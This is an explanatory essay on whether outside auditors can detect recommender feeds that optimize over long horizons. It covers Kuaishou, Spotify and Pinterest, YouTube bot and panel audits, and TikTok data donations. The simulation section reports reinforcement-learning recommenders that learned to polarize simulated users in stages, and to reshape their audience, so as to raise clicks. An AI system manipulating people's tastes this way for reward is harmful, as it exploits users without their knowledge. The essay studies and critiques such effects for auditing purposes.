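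Kuaishou's engineers had trouble observing this future. The company cannot store the full history of every pair of user and creator, and the engineers could link only 47% of encounters to the pair's previous one. They therefore trained a second model to predict the pair's situation at the next encounter, and used its predictions as training data. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor policy without any sign of it. A published γ therefore describes what the engineers aimed for, and the finished system may be worse at looking ahead than they intended. The choice of γ may also matter less than expected. Li and colleagues tried several values in tests on simulated users, and every version beat the alternatives on session length and watch time. An outsider who saw only those gains could not have worked out which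 γ produced them.

RecoMind's results would also mislead an auditor who inferred the objective from whichever metric rose most. Its reward counts only saves, but long watches rose much more than saves did, so the auditor would conclude that the system maximises watching. A likely reason is that, in training, the session ends when the simulated user leaves. A video that prompts an exit rules out any saves that might have followed, so keeping people watching can increase the reward even though the reward doesn't count watching directly.

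Spotify's system recommends podcasts that the user hasn't heard before. It scores each show by multiplying the probability that someone who sees it will try it by the number of days, out of 60, on which someone who tries it is expected to listen. If 10% of people try a show and then listen on 3 days, it scores 0.3. If 6% try another and listen on 8 days, that show scores 0.48 and ranks higher. As in Pinterest's model of saved pins, the long horizon comes entirely from the number that the model predicts.

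The version that Spotify used for comparison had the same 60-day goal, but it learned only from people who had found a show at least 60 days earlier, so it had to give new shows a standard estimate. The new version also used the incomplete records of more recent listeners, since the first ten days or so already predict the total fairly well. Across all shows, lasting listening rose while the number of shows that people tried fell slightly. The feed gave up some immediate response for later use, even though Spotify had only improved its forecasts and kept the same horizon. An auditor who compared the two feeds could easily have concluded that Spotify had started to look further ahead. The tradeoff didn't appear among recently released shows. People tried nearly 30% more of those they were shown and listened to them on over 50% more days.

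In Pinterest's new model, a predicted save followed by a return to the pin counted 1.27 times as much as an ordinary save. Users returned to tap on only about 9% of saved pins within seven days. Total time in the app rose by 0.39%. Saves increased more for topics such as beauty and architecture, where the model had predicted many saves followed by returns, and did worst for topics such as finance and health, where it had predicted few.

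### How many users it takes to see the effect

RecoMind's rise of 15.81% is about 750 times as large as Kuaishou's rise of 0.021%, even though Kuaishou's system optimizes over a much longer period, partly because the two figures measure different things. A feed directly controls which video comes next, so it strongly influences how many videos people watch in a visit. Whether they open the app next week also depends on habit, friends, notifications and free time. RecoMind was also compared with a baseline that was fairly easy to beat, because it ranked videos by predicted saves alone. A one-step model that also used predicted watching might have achieved part of the gain.

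A standard rule of thumb gives the number of users needed in each of two equal groups to detect a change in retention:

$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

Here p is the share of users who return anyway, and δ is the difference to detect. With this many users, an experiment has about an 80% chance of finding a real difference of size δ at the usual 5% significance level.

Li and colleagues don't give p, or say whether the 0.021% is a rise in percentage points or relative to the old rate. Suppose that 80% of users return each week and that the rise is in percentage points, from 80% to 80.021%. Then

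$$n\approx\frac{16\times0.8\times0.2}{0.00021^2}\approx 58\text{ million}$$

If the rise is relative, the new rate is only 80.017% and each group needs about 91 million users. With a return rate of 50%, each group needs about 91 million users if the rise is absolute and 363 million if it is relative. Kuaishou could give the new system to fewer users than this by comparing them with everyone else. If the other 80% of users served as the control, about 36 million treated users would be enough to detect an absolute rise from a return rate of 80%.

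Detecting RecoMind's effect would take far fewer people. The number of long watches is a count, not a yes-or-no outcome, so its variance replaces p(1 − p) in the formula. If the standard deviation between users were twice the average, each group would need 16 × 2² / 0.1581², or about 2,600 users. A determined research team could recruit that many. With 1,000 people in each group, the team could reliably detect changes in weekly retention only down to about 5 percentage points, some 240 times the size of Kuaishou's change.

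Li and colleagues call a gain of 0.02% highly significant at Kuaishou's scale and say it reflects "millions of additional active users". That figure seems too high, since 0.021% of even a billion users is 210,000. But a company can have good reason to launch a system for an effect this small, especially if it expects to accumulate many such gains.

Even with enough recruits, an outsider couldn't compare the two systems properly, because only the company can randomly assign people to the new system or the old one. Once the company has launched the new system to everybody, no comparison group is left. Comparing retention before and after the launch is a poor substitute, because a school holiday or a popular series could easily move weekly retention by more than 0.021 points, and Kuaishou's own test ran in November and December.

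So outsiders are unlikely to detect a long-horizon system by its effect on retention. They have a better chance of detecting it by what the feed shows, which can change considerably while retention barely changes, as happened with Pinterest's topics. Simulations offer some predictions about which changes to look for.

### Simulations of feeds that change their users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans, describes a simulated feed that recommends 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan, so each right-wing article this user sees raises their chance of clicking on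 later left-wing ones, up to 75%. They based this assumption on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization, but heavily simplified the effect.

The recommender used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much total reward will follow each choice. It learned a three-stage strategy for left-wing users. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed centrist and left-wing articles and identified the type of user. In the second quarter, it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked. In the second half, when these users had become more partisan, it showed them mainly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users.

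This can increase total clicks. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks, so eight of them lose 2.4. If 15 left-wing articles follow, they make up the loss, ignoring discounting, once the chance of a click on each has risen by 0.16, from 40% to 56%. Near the end of the session, the same eight articles would reduce total clicks because too few recommendations remain to make up the loss.

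A much simpler recommender earned about as much reward. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had received the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that the Q-learning system repeatedly learned to polarize users, even though a comparable reward was available without deliberately doing so. Because the rewards were similar, a company that tracked only total clicks might not notice which of the two strategies its feed had adopted. However, the simulation assumed that recommendations can polarize users, so the experiment shows that a planner can find and exploit such an effect, but not that real feeds affect users this way.

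In the simulated news feed by Krueger and colleagues, a recommender can also make prediction easier by changing who uses the service. Showing an article raises a user's interest in similar articles. It also makes that type of user more or less likely to come back, depending on how much the article interested them. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually made up almost the whole audience, even without the outer loop that copies the most successful learners. The loop increased the total amount of change among recommenders that predicted clicks with more than about 60% accuracy and reduced it among less accurate ones.

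One of their side experiments shows that an agent can appear to plan ahead while giving no weight to future reward. In a game where cooperating lowers reward in the current round and raises it in the next, a Q-learning agent with γ = 0 and no outer loop kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. Because the agent usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated in rounds that followed cooperation, and those rounds gave higher rewards. It mistakenly credited its current move with reward that the previous one had earned.

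In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict, before a recommender was deployed, how it would change people's tastes. They trained a model on records of what users had been offered and what they chose, to infer each user's tastes and how they develop. They then used the model to simulate users' choices under a new recommender, adding each simulated choice to the history before predicting the next one. In their test environment, the predictions were nearly as accurate as those made using the true rules by which tastes changed.

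To judge the changes in users' tastes, the researchers compared them with the "natural" course those tastes would have taken under random recommendations. Their measure is how much less a user would value the items they chose if their tastes had followed that course. If someone now values the videos they watch at 8 but would otherwise have valued them at 5, the difference is 3. A long-horizon recommender, trained by reinforcement learning, drove people's tastes towards a single point. A myopic recommender pushed them in the same direction, but less strongly, while random recommendations let them drift the other way. The long-horizon recommender scored 35% worse than the myopic one, which scored 40% worse than a system that the researchers had penalized for moving tastes off their natural course.

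A platform could apply this method to its own records, but an outsider would struggle because donated viewing histories leave out the items a user was offered and didn't choose. The method also works best when the records come from many recommenders, and it assumes the researcher knows how people's choices follow from their tastes. An outsider also can't give real users a random feed to see how their tastes would change naturally.

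### Traces to look for

The clearest prediction is an early sacrifice, in which the feed first shows items that get a weak response and later shows items that do better because the user saw the earlier ones. Myopic systems can produce the same sequence when they explore. The crude recommender in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation showed plenty of unpopular articles in its first ten recommendations because it didn't yet know what the user liked. Real feeds also have to explore with new accounts, which most sock puppets are, so an auditor could find weak items followed by strong ones on almost any platform. Exploration should spread over many kinds of content and fade as the system learns. In the simulation's polarizing strategy, by contrast, the unpopular articles came mostly after the system had identified the user, and nearly all of them came from one side.

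Drift in users' tastes is weaker evidence. Suppose someone has a 30% chance of clicking on cooking videos and a 28% chance of clicking on sport, and each video they see raises their chance of clicking on that subject by one percentage point. A feed that always shows the more clickable subject will pick cooking every time. After 20 videos, the chance for cooking is 50%, while sport is still at 28%. The user's tastes have changed a lot, even though the feed compared only immediate clicks. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, the myopic recommender shifted tastes in the same direction as the long-horizon one, so the direction of drift doesn't distinguish the two. The amount might, but only if the auditor knows how much drift a myopic version of the same feed would cause.

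Krueger and colleagues' results without the outer loop show that a changing audience has the same weakness. The change is also hard to observe, because sock puppets don't lose interest and leave, and a panel may lose track of the people who do.

Long sessions with a low click rate are another possible sign of long-term optimization. When Li and colleagues tested their system on simulated users, sessions were more than six times as long as with an ordinary ranking model, but users clicked 50% of the items instead of 59%. A system that plans ahead might show items that get fewer clicks if they keep the session going. But longer sessions could also lower the click rate without any planning, if the best items come first and users reach more of the weaker ones. To rule this out, an auditor would have to compare items at the same position in the session.

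A feed may also shift towards content that people come back to, as Pinterest's and Spotify's did. A myopic feed would do this too if the same content gets more clicks today. The informative items are those that get a weak response now but bring people back later, like video B in the earlier example. An outsider needs separate evidence to identify them. The shift also doesn't necessarily make a feed less diverse. Ben Ayed and colleagues found no change in the diversity of recommendations with RecoMind, although its horizon was only one visit.

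The most useful trace in these simulations may be which users are shown content that gets a low immediate response. Kasirzadeh and Evans's system hardly used the polarizing strategy on centrist users, whose tastes it could not shift, and instead showed them what they already liked. Ordinary exploration would have affected centrists as much as anyone else, and a bonus for opposing views would have applied to them too. An auditor could therefore look for low-response content that a feed shows mainly to the people it is likely to change, and shows less often when little time remains to benefit. The auditor would first need to know whom the content changes, which would take an experiment on real people. As in the test with paired accounts, a one-step model trained to predict returns could produce the same pattern.

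## YouTube: bots, web panels and bots that copy real users

YouTube is one of the platforms that outsiders have audited most, mainly to find out whether its recommendations lead people towards extreme political videos, a path that critics call a rabbit hole. A rabbit hole would resemble the drift in users' tastes that appeared in the simulations, but a myopic feed can also cause that drift. These audits weren't designed to measure a planning horizon, but they show how much an auditor's findings depend on the method.

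*Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) covers 23 studies of whether YouTube's recommendations lead to "problematic" content, such as conspiracy theories, extremism and videos unsafe for children. Fourteen found that they did, seven had mixed results and two found that they did not. But only four of the 23 gave their accounts a search and watch history, so the other 19 show more about which videos YouTube links together than about what it recommends to a user with a history.

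### Bots with political tastes

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) gave 100,000 bots a political history. They scored videos from −1 (furthest left) to +1 (furthest right) based on which accounts the people who shared them on Twitter followed. If those people followed 16 prominent right-wing accounts and 4 left-wing ones, the video scored (16 − 4) / 20 = +0.6, just enough to count as very right. Each bot watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, for 30 seconds each. It then recorded its homepage, opened a randomly chosen training video and followed the "up next" recommendation for 20 steps, as YouTube's autoplay would.

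The homepages matched the bots' politics. The first recommendation was very right for 65.5% of the very-right bots and very left for 58% of the very-left ones. The videos hardly became more extreme as the bots followed the recommendations, with the mean slant moving from +0.77 to +0.79 for very-right accounts and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones. But these averages could not have changed much, because they cover only videos in the bot's own category, and every very-right video scores at least +0.6.

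Haroon and colleagues also used existing lists of conspiratorial, extremist and otherwise problematic channels. The share of recommendations from these channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth and then declined, probably because the lists leave out channels that appear deeper in the trail. About 36% of the bots met at least one such recommendation. The recommendations don't have to get worse along the way for this to happen. With a constant 2% chance at each of 20 steps, a third of the bots would meet one.

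The bots accepted every recommendation, and Haroon and colleagues had no data on what real users click. Their results therefore apply to a user who watches whatever is recommended, without searching for videos or getting bored.

### Why similar bots can disagree

Haroon and colleagues also found signs that the recommender leans right. Bots that had watched equal numbers of very-left and very-right videos received mostly right-leaning recommendations on their homepages. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, reached the opposite conclusion with 360 accounts on phones. Only 3% of the recommendations to new accounts were for news and politics, but 42% of these were left-wing and 6% right-wing, with most of the rest in the centre. When accounts watched 30 videos of one leaning and then switched to another, their recommendations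 moved away from the first leaning faster if it was right-wing than if it was left-wing.

*How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube’s Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) examines how such contradictions arise. The study used synchronised bots that differed in only one respect and compared the resulting differences with those between bots with identical settings. Each bot watched 32 training videos and then a "seed" video, from which it followed recommendations ten steps deep.

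The seed video affected the popularity of the recommended videos more than all the training videos together. Swapping a mainstream seed for a fringe one changed the average number of views by 1.5 to 2.9 million more than the usual variation between identical bots, while swapping the whole training set changed it by 0.8 to 1.8 million. Between the first step and the tenth, average views fell from 13.7 million to 6 million, and the variety of channels fell from the equivalent of about 24 equally common channels to about nine. A feed that simply kept picking videos similar to the last one would also narrow like this, so the narrowing alone doesn't show that the feed was steering its users.

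Chandio and colleagues found no significant difference between bots that watched 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of each video, or between logged-in accounts and browsers that only kept YouTube's cookies. They used only a handful of bots per setting, so they could have missed moderate differences. The two political audits handled accounts, watch time and seeds differently, and these results suggest that seeds are the most likely of the three to explain why the audits disagreed. The audits also classified videos differently, with Haroon and colleagues scoring individual videos and Ibrahim and colleagues relying on categories of channels. YouTube may also have changed between the audits, since Haroon and colleagues had deposited their data by July 2022 and Ibrahim and colleagues began in December.

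Recent videos have a strong influence, so in the paired-account test described earlier, even a difference in the last video the two accounts watched could hide or mimic an effect of their return habits.

### What people watch and what YouTube offers them

Web panels record the behaviour of real users instead of simulating it with bots. *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020), by Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues, analysed the browsing records of 309,813 Americans from January 2016 to December 2019, including 21.4 million YouTube views. On average, far-right videos did not make up a growing share of what people watched as a session went on, as they should have if recommendations were steadily drawing people towards them.

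But these records list only what people watched, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not see videos that YouTube recommended and the user ignored. Suppose 5% of the videos someone watches are far-right. The record would look the same whether YouTube offered such videos in 5% of its recommendations and the user chose evenly among everything on offer, or offered them in 30% and the user was only an eighth as likely to click on them as on other videos. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for long-horizon optimization, because a feed that sacrifices immediate response for later gain would show people videos that they mostly ignore at first, and the record omits those videos.

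In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) studied 1,181 Americans who used a browser extension between 21 July and 31 December 2020. The extension saved a copy of each YouTube video page they opened, and the saved pages contained 8.3 million recommendations. The researchers used experts' lists of "alternative" channels, such as men's-rights and "anti-social justice" ones, and "extremist" channels, such as white-supremacist ones.

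Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. YouTube very rarely recommended alternative or extremist videos alongside ordinary ones, but they made up 54% of the recommendations alongside extremist videos. When people followed a recommendation from an extremist video, they chose an alternative or extremist one 74% of the time. These viewers therefore chose such videos more often than YouTube offered them, which viewing records alone could not have shown.

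Chen and colleagues counted rabbit holes by starting with every case in which someone followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video, then adding conditions one at a time.

| Condition added at each step | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new video came from a more extreme type of channel than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
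| The person did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

By the strictest definition, about one visit in 10,000 was a rabbit hole. This definition excludes people who already subscribed to a channel of the same type, who account for 93% of the views of alternative channels and 85% of the views of extremist ones. Chen and colleagues point out that recommendations may have introduced some of these subscribers to the content in earlier years, especially before YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to promote "borderline" content less. The typical participant stayed in the study for 133 days. If a feed had changed someone's tastes over the year before that, the resulting subscription would have looked like the person's own choice.

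The extension also did not record activity on phones, and Chen and colleagues treat their counts as a lower bound. Even a complete record of what YouTube offered would not have shown what the same people would have watched if they had relied either more or less on the recommender.

### Bots that copy real users

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, combined a panel with sock puppets to make that comparison. They used desktop browsing records from 87,988 Americans, covering October 2021 to December 2022. From people who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, they took sequences of 120 consecutive videos. They selected 125 of these sequences for the main experiment, 32 from viewers of centrist news and 93 from viewers of far-right news. They oversampled far-right histories because these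 made up only about 1% of all the sequences.

For each sequence, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos in the same order. One bot then continued with the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. Another always took the top video in the sidebar, the list of suggestions beside the current video. The other two picked at random, one from the first 30 videos in the sidebar and one from the first 15 on the homepage. Since all four bots had the same history, any consistent difference afterwards between the first bot and the other three must come from following YouTube's recommendations instead of the person's actual viewing. The researchers repeated the procedure two or three times for most sequences, because even identical accounts receive somewhat different recommendations.

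On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that followed the user. The gap was small for centrist viewers and largest for heavy viewers of far-right content. Each far-right video among the first 60 widened the expected gap by about 0.003, so thirty would widen it by 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation of the videos' partisanship scores. Results varied widely around these averages, since the regressions explained only 3% to 7% of the variation.

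The gap stayed about the same over the 60 videos, so the recommendations didn't start out moderate and become extreme later, at least within that span. The earlier panel had shown that people who watch several far-right videos in quick succession go on to watch more of them. Even after such bursts, the recommendations were generally more moderate than what the user went on to watch, which suggests that the bursts reflected a change in the user's interests rather than an overreaction by YouTube.

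Hosseinmardi and colleagues interpret the gap as the user's preference for partisan content. But recommendations had helped to produce the real histories. If YouTube had spent years building up someone's taste for far-right videos, that taste would appear in both the shared first half and the user's later viewing, and the experiment would count it as the user's own. The method measures what the recommender does over the next 60 videos to a person with a given past. A feed with a horizon of months could have had most of its effect before then.

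The bots also compressed several months of viewing into two or three days. They halved the real watch times and the pauses between videos, and capped the pauses at 20 minutes. A bot copying someone who opened YouTube every evening would therefore have looked much the same as one copying someone who stayed away for a week at a time. Hosseinmardi and colleagues doubt that the speed changed the recommendations much, but cannot rule it out. This may be a minor problem for a study of political slant, but it would invalidate a study of retention, which needs realistic return habits.

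### Memory and planning

In another experiment, the same researchers measured how quickly a user's earlier viewing stops affecting YouTube's recommendations. They chose 44 far-right histories and had some bots watch 30 videos from each, while others watched 120. All the bots then switched to a centrist viewer's history. Within about 30 videos, far-right recommendations had almost disappeared from the sidebar, whether the earlier history was short or long. After the short history, the homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still showed a few far-right videos after 90. The homepage changed more slowly after the long history.

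This forgetting time measures how far back in a user's history a system looks, which doesn't by itself show how far ahead it plans. Suppose a feed's state consists only of the last 30 videos the user watched. Once a former far-right viewer has watched 30 centrist videos, that viewer is in the same state as someone who watched the same 30 after years of centrist viewing. The feed will treat them alike whether the discount factor γ is 0 or 0.99, because γ can't make the feed act differently for two users in the same state. However, a myopic feed that averages over the last 1,000 videos would still recommend some far-right content hundreds of videos after the switch, even though it optimizes only for the next click.

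So the homepage's slower change and the sidebar's quicker change don't show whether either is planning or myopic. The sidebar may adapt quickly because it depends heavily on the video that is playing, which would also fit the seed video's influence in Chandio and colleagues' experiments. The two studies disagree on a practical point, however. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used logged-in accounts because logged-out browsing had behaved differently in their tests.

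A recommender with a very short memory couldn't carry out some plans. The simulated recommender that polarized users in stages, for example, had to track which stage it had reached. A feed with a memory of only 30 videos could hardly follow such a strategy over several hundred. But YouTube's homepage evidently has a longer memory, and a company can store information about users that a particular list of recommendations doesn't use.

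### Experiments on whether slanted recommendations change people

A feed can gain from making its users more partisan only if its recommendations can do that. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this in four experiments with 8,883 people. They built a YouTube-like website with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

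In three of the experiments, participants answered questions about their views and came back about a week later to watch a first video and choose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four others. In the slanted version, three of these took the same side as the video just watched and one took the opposite side. In the balanced version, two took each side. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average and then answered questions about their views again. In the fourth experiment, participants could not choose videos and instead watched a sequence that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

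In the slanted version, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than in the balanced version, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. Random picks would have shifted by about 12 points, so the different mix on offer is enough to explain the change. Attitudes hardly changed. The first three experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most comparisons found no significant effect. The two exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where views became 0.03 more conservative among conservatives and 0.05 more conservative among moderates who had started with a conservative video.

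These results make it less plausible that a feed could polarize most of its users within a single visit, as the simulated recommender did. They don't settle the matter, because the simulation assumed a change in what people click, while Liu and colleagues measured opinions. Liu and colleagues also say they cannot rule out effects from months or years of exposure, or effects on small groups of susceptible people. A retention-driven system could influence users over that longer period.

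The effects on watch time are better evidence about objectives. When the recommendations were slanted, moderates who started with a liberal video spent 7.3 minutes longer on the site in one experiment, and moderates who started with a conservative video spent 4.9 minutes less in another. Liu and colleagues suggest that their "moderates" leaned somewhat liberal and may have disliked a run of conservative videos. If so, a feed that maximised only minutes watched in the current session would give some people slanted recommendations and others balanced ones, without any political goal.

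### What the audits reveal about YouTube's objective

Political slant is therefore a poor guide to what YouTube maximises. For example, a penalty on borderline content would explain the finding that its recommendations were more moderate than what heavy far-right users watched. YouTube has said that its 2019 changes halved the watch time such content gets from recommendations. A myopic feed with imprecise predictions might also produce this result, because it would fill some slots with more typical videos. A long-horizon feed could do the same if it predicted that constantly showing people extreme videos would eventually drive them away. A preference for popular videos seems less likely, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues found no consistent difference in popularity between the recommendations and what users watched.

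The evidence is better against the claim that YouTube, after 2019, led typical users step by step to increasingly extreme videos. Results from Haroon and colleagues' bots, Chen and colleagues' participants and the counterfactual bots all point against it, although each method has different weaknesses. But that claim is about the content of recommendations. A feed could be optimized for return visits over many months by recommending cookery and football, and none of these studies would have detected it. YouTube's engineers had described a recommender that gives each video credit for later rewards, but it is hard to name a result in these audits that would have been different without it.

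Auditors could examine the horizon more directly by combining the counterfactual bots with the paired-account test. Both accounts in a pair would start by copying the same real person's history at normal speed. This would take months instead of days, and it would not remove the test's main weakness, which is that return habits correlate with differences in taste.

All of these data describe earlier versions of YouTube. The large panel ended in December 2019 and Chen and colleagues' panel a year later. Ibrahim and colleagues' bots finished in January 2023, and the counterfactual bots ran in early 2023. Hosseinmardi and colleagues consider it impossible to recreate the recommender as it was before 2019, so they could not test whether that year's changes explain why earlier reports were more alarming. Their own measurements are now more than three years old, and an auditor would have to run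 the bots again to learn whether the sidebar still stops reflecting a user's earlier viewing within 30 videos.

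## TikTok: donated viewing histories and a leaked company document

People mostly watch TikTok on phones, where browser extensions like those in the YouTube panels don't work, so researchers have asked users to donate the records TikTok keeps about them. In *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues (2024) used 9.2 million video views donated by 347 people to infer what the feed favours. Weeks before they started recruiting, the New York Times had reported on an internal TikTok document about the same subject. Auditors can therefore compare an inference made from outside the company with a source from inside it, which is rarely possible.

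### What the files contain

European law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, and TikTok also provides one to users in other countries. The donors requested their files in the app, waited a few days and uploaded them through a website that first removed private messages and other identifying details. Donors earned $5 for a viewing history and could earn $20 in total if they added every optional record and a survey. Zannettou and colleagues advertised on Twitter and to American Facebook users, but about half the donors lived in Africa, and 91% were 34 or younger. Some people tried to get paid twice, and the researchers caught 31 duplicate donations.

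For each video, the history gives only a link and the time the user started watching. It doesn't show how long they watched, why TikTok chose the video or what else it could have shown. The researchers therefore took the gap between one start time and the next as the viewing time. If one video starts at 20:00:00 and the next at 20:00:12, the user watched the first for 12 seconds, which isn't enough to finish a 15-second video. They treated gaps of more than 105 seconds as breaks, so they had no viewing time for the last video of each visit. They looked up the videos' lengths online, but about 17% had disappeared or become private. Two months of likes were missing for every donor, possibly because of a fault in TikTok's logging.

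TikTok compiles these files itself, so researchers have to either test them or take them on trust. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2025) compared TikTok's file with the log of a bot that ran through about thirty viewing sessions in late 2024. The file contained every view and like, with start times within five seconds of those in the log. But the bot watched each video for at least 15 seconds, so the result may not hold for videos that people skip immediately. A five-second error can also matter when researchers infer viewing time from start times. If TikTok records the next video as starting five seconds early, a 15-second video that the user finished will look two-thirds watched.

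The files also cover different lengths of time. Among 49 donors who had used TikTok for at least 450 days, Karnam and colleagues found that some received about 180 days of viewing history and others about 455, even within the same country. Six months of records aren't enough to measure a feed's effects over a year. Instagram's files were much less useful, since they covered two weeks at most and left out the videos the bot had watched in the Reels feed.

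### More viewing, but no more finishing

Zannettou and colleagues aligned the histories so that day 1 is the first active day in each file. Donors watched an average of 107 videos on day 1 and consistently more than 200 a day after 80 days. The researchers report that daily viewing time also doubled after 80 days, but their figures, 29 minutes on day 1 and just over 50 after 120 days, are closer to a rise of three quarters. The share of videos that donors liked rose from 6% to 12% for accounts they didn't follow and from 12% to 18% for accounts they did.

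The share of videos users watched to the end hardly changed, at about 45%. Users skipped 24% of videos within the first fifth of the running time. The researchers had expected the completed share to rise as the feed learned each person's interests. Because time spent and likes grew instead, they inferred that TikTok's algorithm probably prioritizes those over completed videos.

Zannettou and colleagues offer two explanations for the unfinished videos and leave it to future work to decide between them. It may be too hard to predict which short videos someone will finish. Or TikTok may be able to choose better videos but deliberately mix in some that people will skip, because an unpredictable mixture keeps people coming back, as gambling does. Only the second explanation would involve a long horizon.

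The share of videos that users finish can stay constant even if a feed optimizes for completion. At 45%, a donor who watches 107 videos a day finishes 48, and one who watches 200 finishes 90. A feed that received one point per finished video would have nearly doubled its daily reward. Zannettou and colleagues acknowledge that users with limited time may also become choosier as the feed improves, which would keep the share flat.

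Showing users videos they don't finish doesn't require planning ahead either. A feed that maximises seconds watched will rank a 60-second video that the user abandons halfway above a 15-second one that the user finishes, because the first gets 30 seconds of viewing and the second gets 15. It would do this even with a discount factor of γ = 0.

### Other reasons for the rise

The study accepted only files that spanned at least three months, and all the donors were still active TikTok users. Suppose 100 people join TikTok and each watches for 30 minutes a day. Half of them gradually increase to 60 minutes, while the other half lose interest and delete the app. Average use across all 100 is still 30 minutes, but a study of only the people who stayed would find that use had doubled.

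Zannettou and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the 26% of donors who had 120 active days and found the same rise, so the rise didn't come from light users dropping out of the average over time. The repeated analysis doesn't account for people who quit TikTok before the study began.

The analysis also leaves out days when a donor didn't open the app. Someone who goes from 30 minutes on five days a week to 50 minutes on three days still watches 150 minutes a week, but would appear to have increased their viewing by two thirds. Retention depends on those missing days, so the study can't show whether people came back more often.

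Habits can also grow without any planning by the feed. People may get used to opening TikTok on the bus or in bed, and a myopic feed will make each visit more enjoyable as it gets better at predicting their tastes. The first weeks on a new app may also be unusual, although many donors were probably not new, since they already followed 40 accounts on average on day 1. That average rose to about 350 after 120 days.

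A later project by the Washington Post suggests that the rise is not universal. *When TikTok Time Adds Up* (Gallagher, 2025) summarises its results for 800 American users. Light users went from 32 minutes a day to 71 within five months, while heavy users stayed at around four hours. People whose first few days were unusually quiet would tend to increase their use anyway. By the same logic, people whose first few days were unusually busy should have cut back, but heavy users as a group didn't. Heavy users may have had little time left to spend on the app, or their habits may already have settled. A feed optimised to increase use over months could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary habit formation.

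Donors also select themselves. For *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces*, Yang, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) invited 1,590 TikTok users to donate their data after they had answered a survey. Of these, 430 signed up, 187 submitted a file and 107 gave a usable one, or 7% of those invited. The researchers turned away 48 people because their histories contained fewer than 90 days of viewing, which probably removed many light users. Based on the survey answers, the researchers classed 27% of all respondents and 36% of donors as "highly likely" to be addicted to TikTok.

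These donors finished about 30% of their videos, compared with 45% in the earlier study. Yang and colleagues calculated their average differently, and nearly all of their donors were American. Videos may also have become longer, because TikTok raised its length limit from three minutes to ten just after the earlier data ended. So the share of videos finished can differ a lot between samples and periods, even though it stayed flat within one of them.

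### How much of the feed is personalized

TikTok may have shown some of the skipped videos as experiments. In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used the histories collected by Zannettou and colleagues to estimate how many videos TikTok chooses to match a user's known interests. They took the first 1,000 videos from each of 220 donors and labelled a video as personalized if it had a suitable link to the donor's earlier activity, such as a shared hashtag with one of the last 50 videos the donor had liked or watched to the end.

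Just over half the videos met this test. But popular hashtags also produce matches by accident. When the researchers shuffled videos between donors, about 20% still passed. Subtracting this noise gives the lower end of their estimate, that TikTok personalizes 30–50% of videos. A slightly different correction gives a figure inside that range. Suppose the method catches every personalized video and wrongly labels 20% of the rest. If p is the true share, then

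$$p+0.2(1-p)=0.5$$

and p is 37.5%. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), a later study that used bots, found results towards the lower end of the range.

The remaining videos aren't necessarily exploration. TikTok may recommend a video because similar users enjoyed it, even if it shares no hashtag or creator with anything in the donor's history. Vombatkere and colleagues suggest that TikTok may show so many apparently unrelated videos to learn more about the user, or because it has found that variety brings people back. Learning about the user could be a form of planning, since the benefit comes only later, but many systems explore by a fixed rule without any estimate of the future.

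They also conclude that likes and follows affect personalization most. The quarter of donors with the most personalized feeds liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for the quarter with the least personalized feeds. This comparison is partly circular because the method labels a video as personalized when it resembles one the user liked. A person who likes more videos will therefore get more such labels even if TikTok ignores likes.

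### Data that could separate the explanations

Researchers could measure how much of the rise comes from studying only people who stayed by recruiting users on the day they join, keeping those who quit in the data, and counting days without viewing as zero. To separate habit from the feed's influence, they could randomly assign new users to the personalized feed or, where TikTok offers one, to a feed without personalization. If use grew equally in both groups, personalization would not be the cause. Faster growth with the personalized feed would mean personalization was responsible for the extra growth, but it would not show long-horizon optimization, because a myopic feed that people enjoy could have the same effect.

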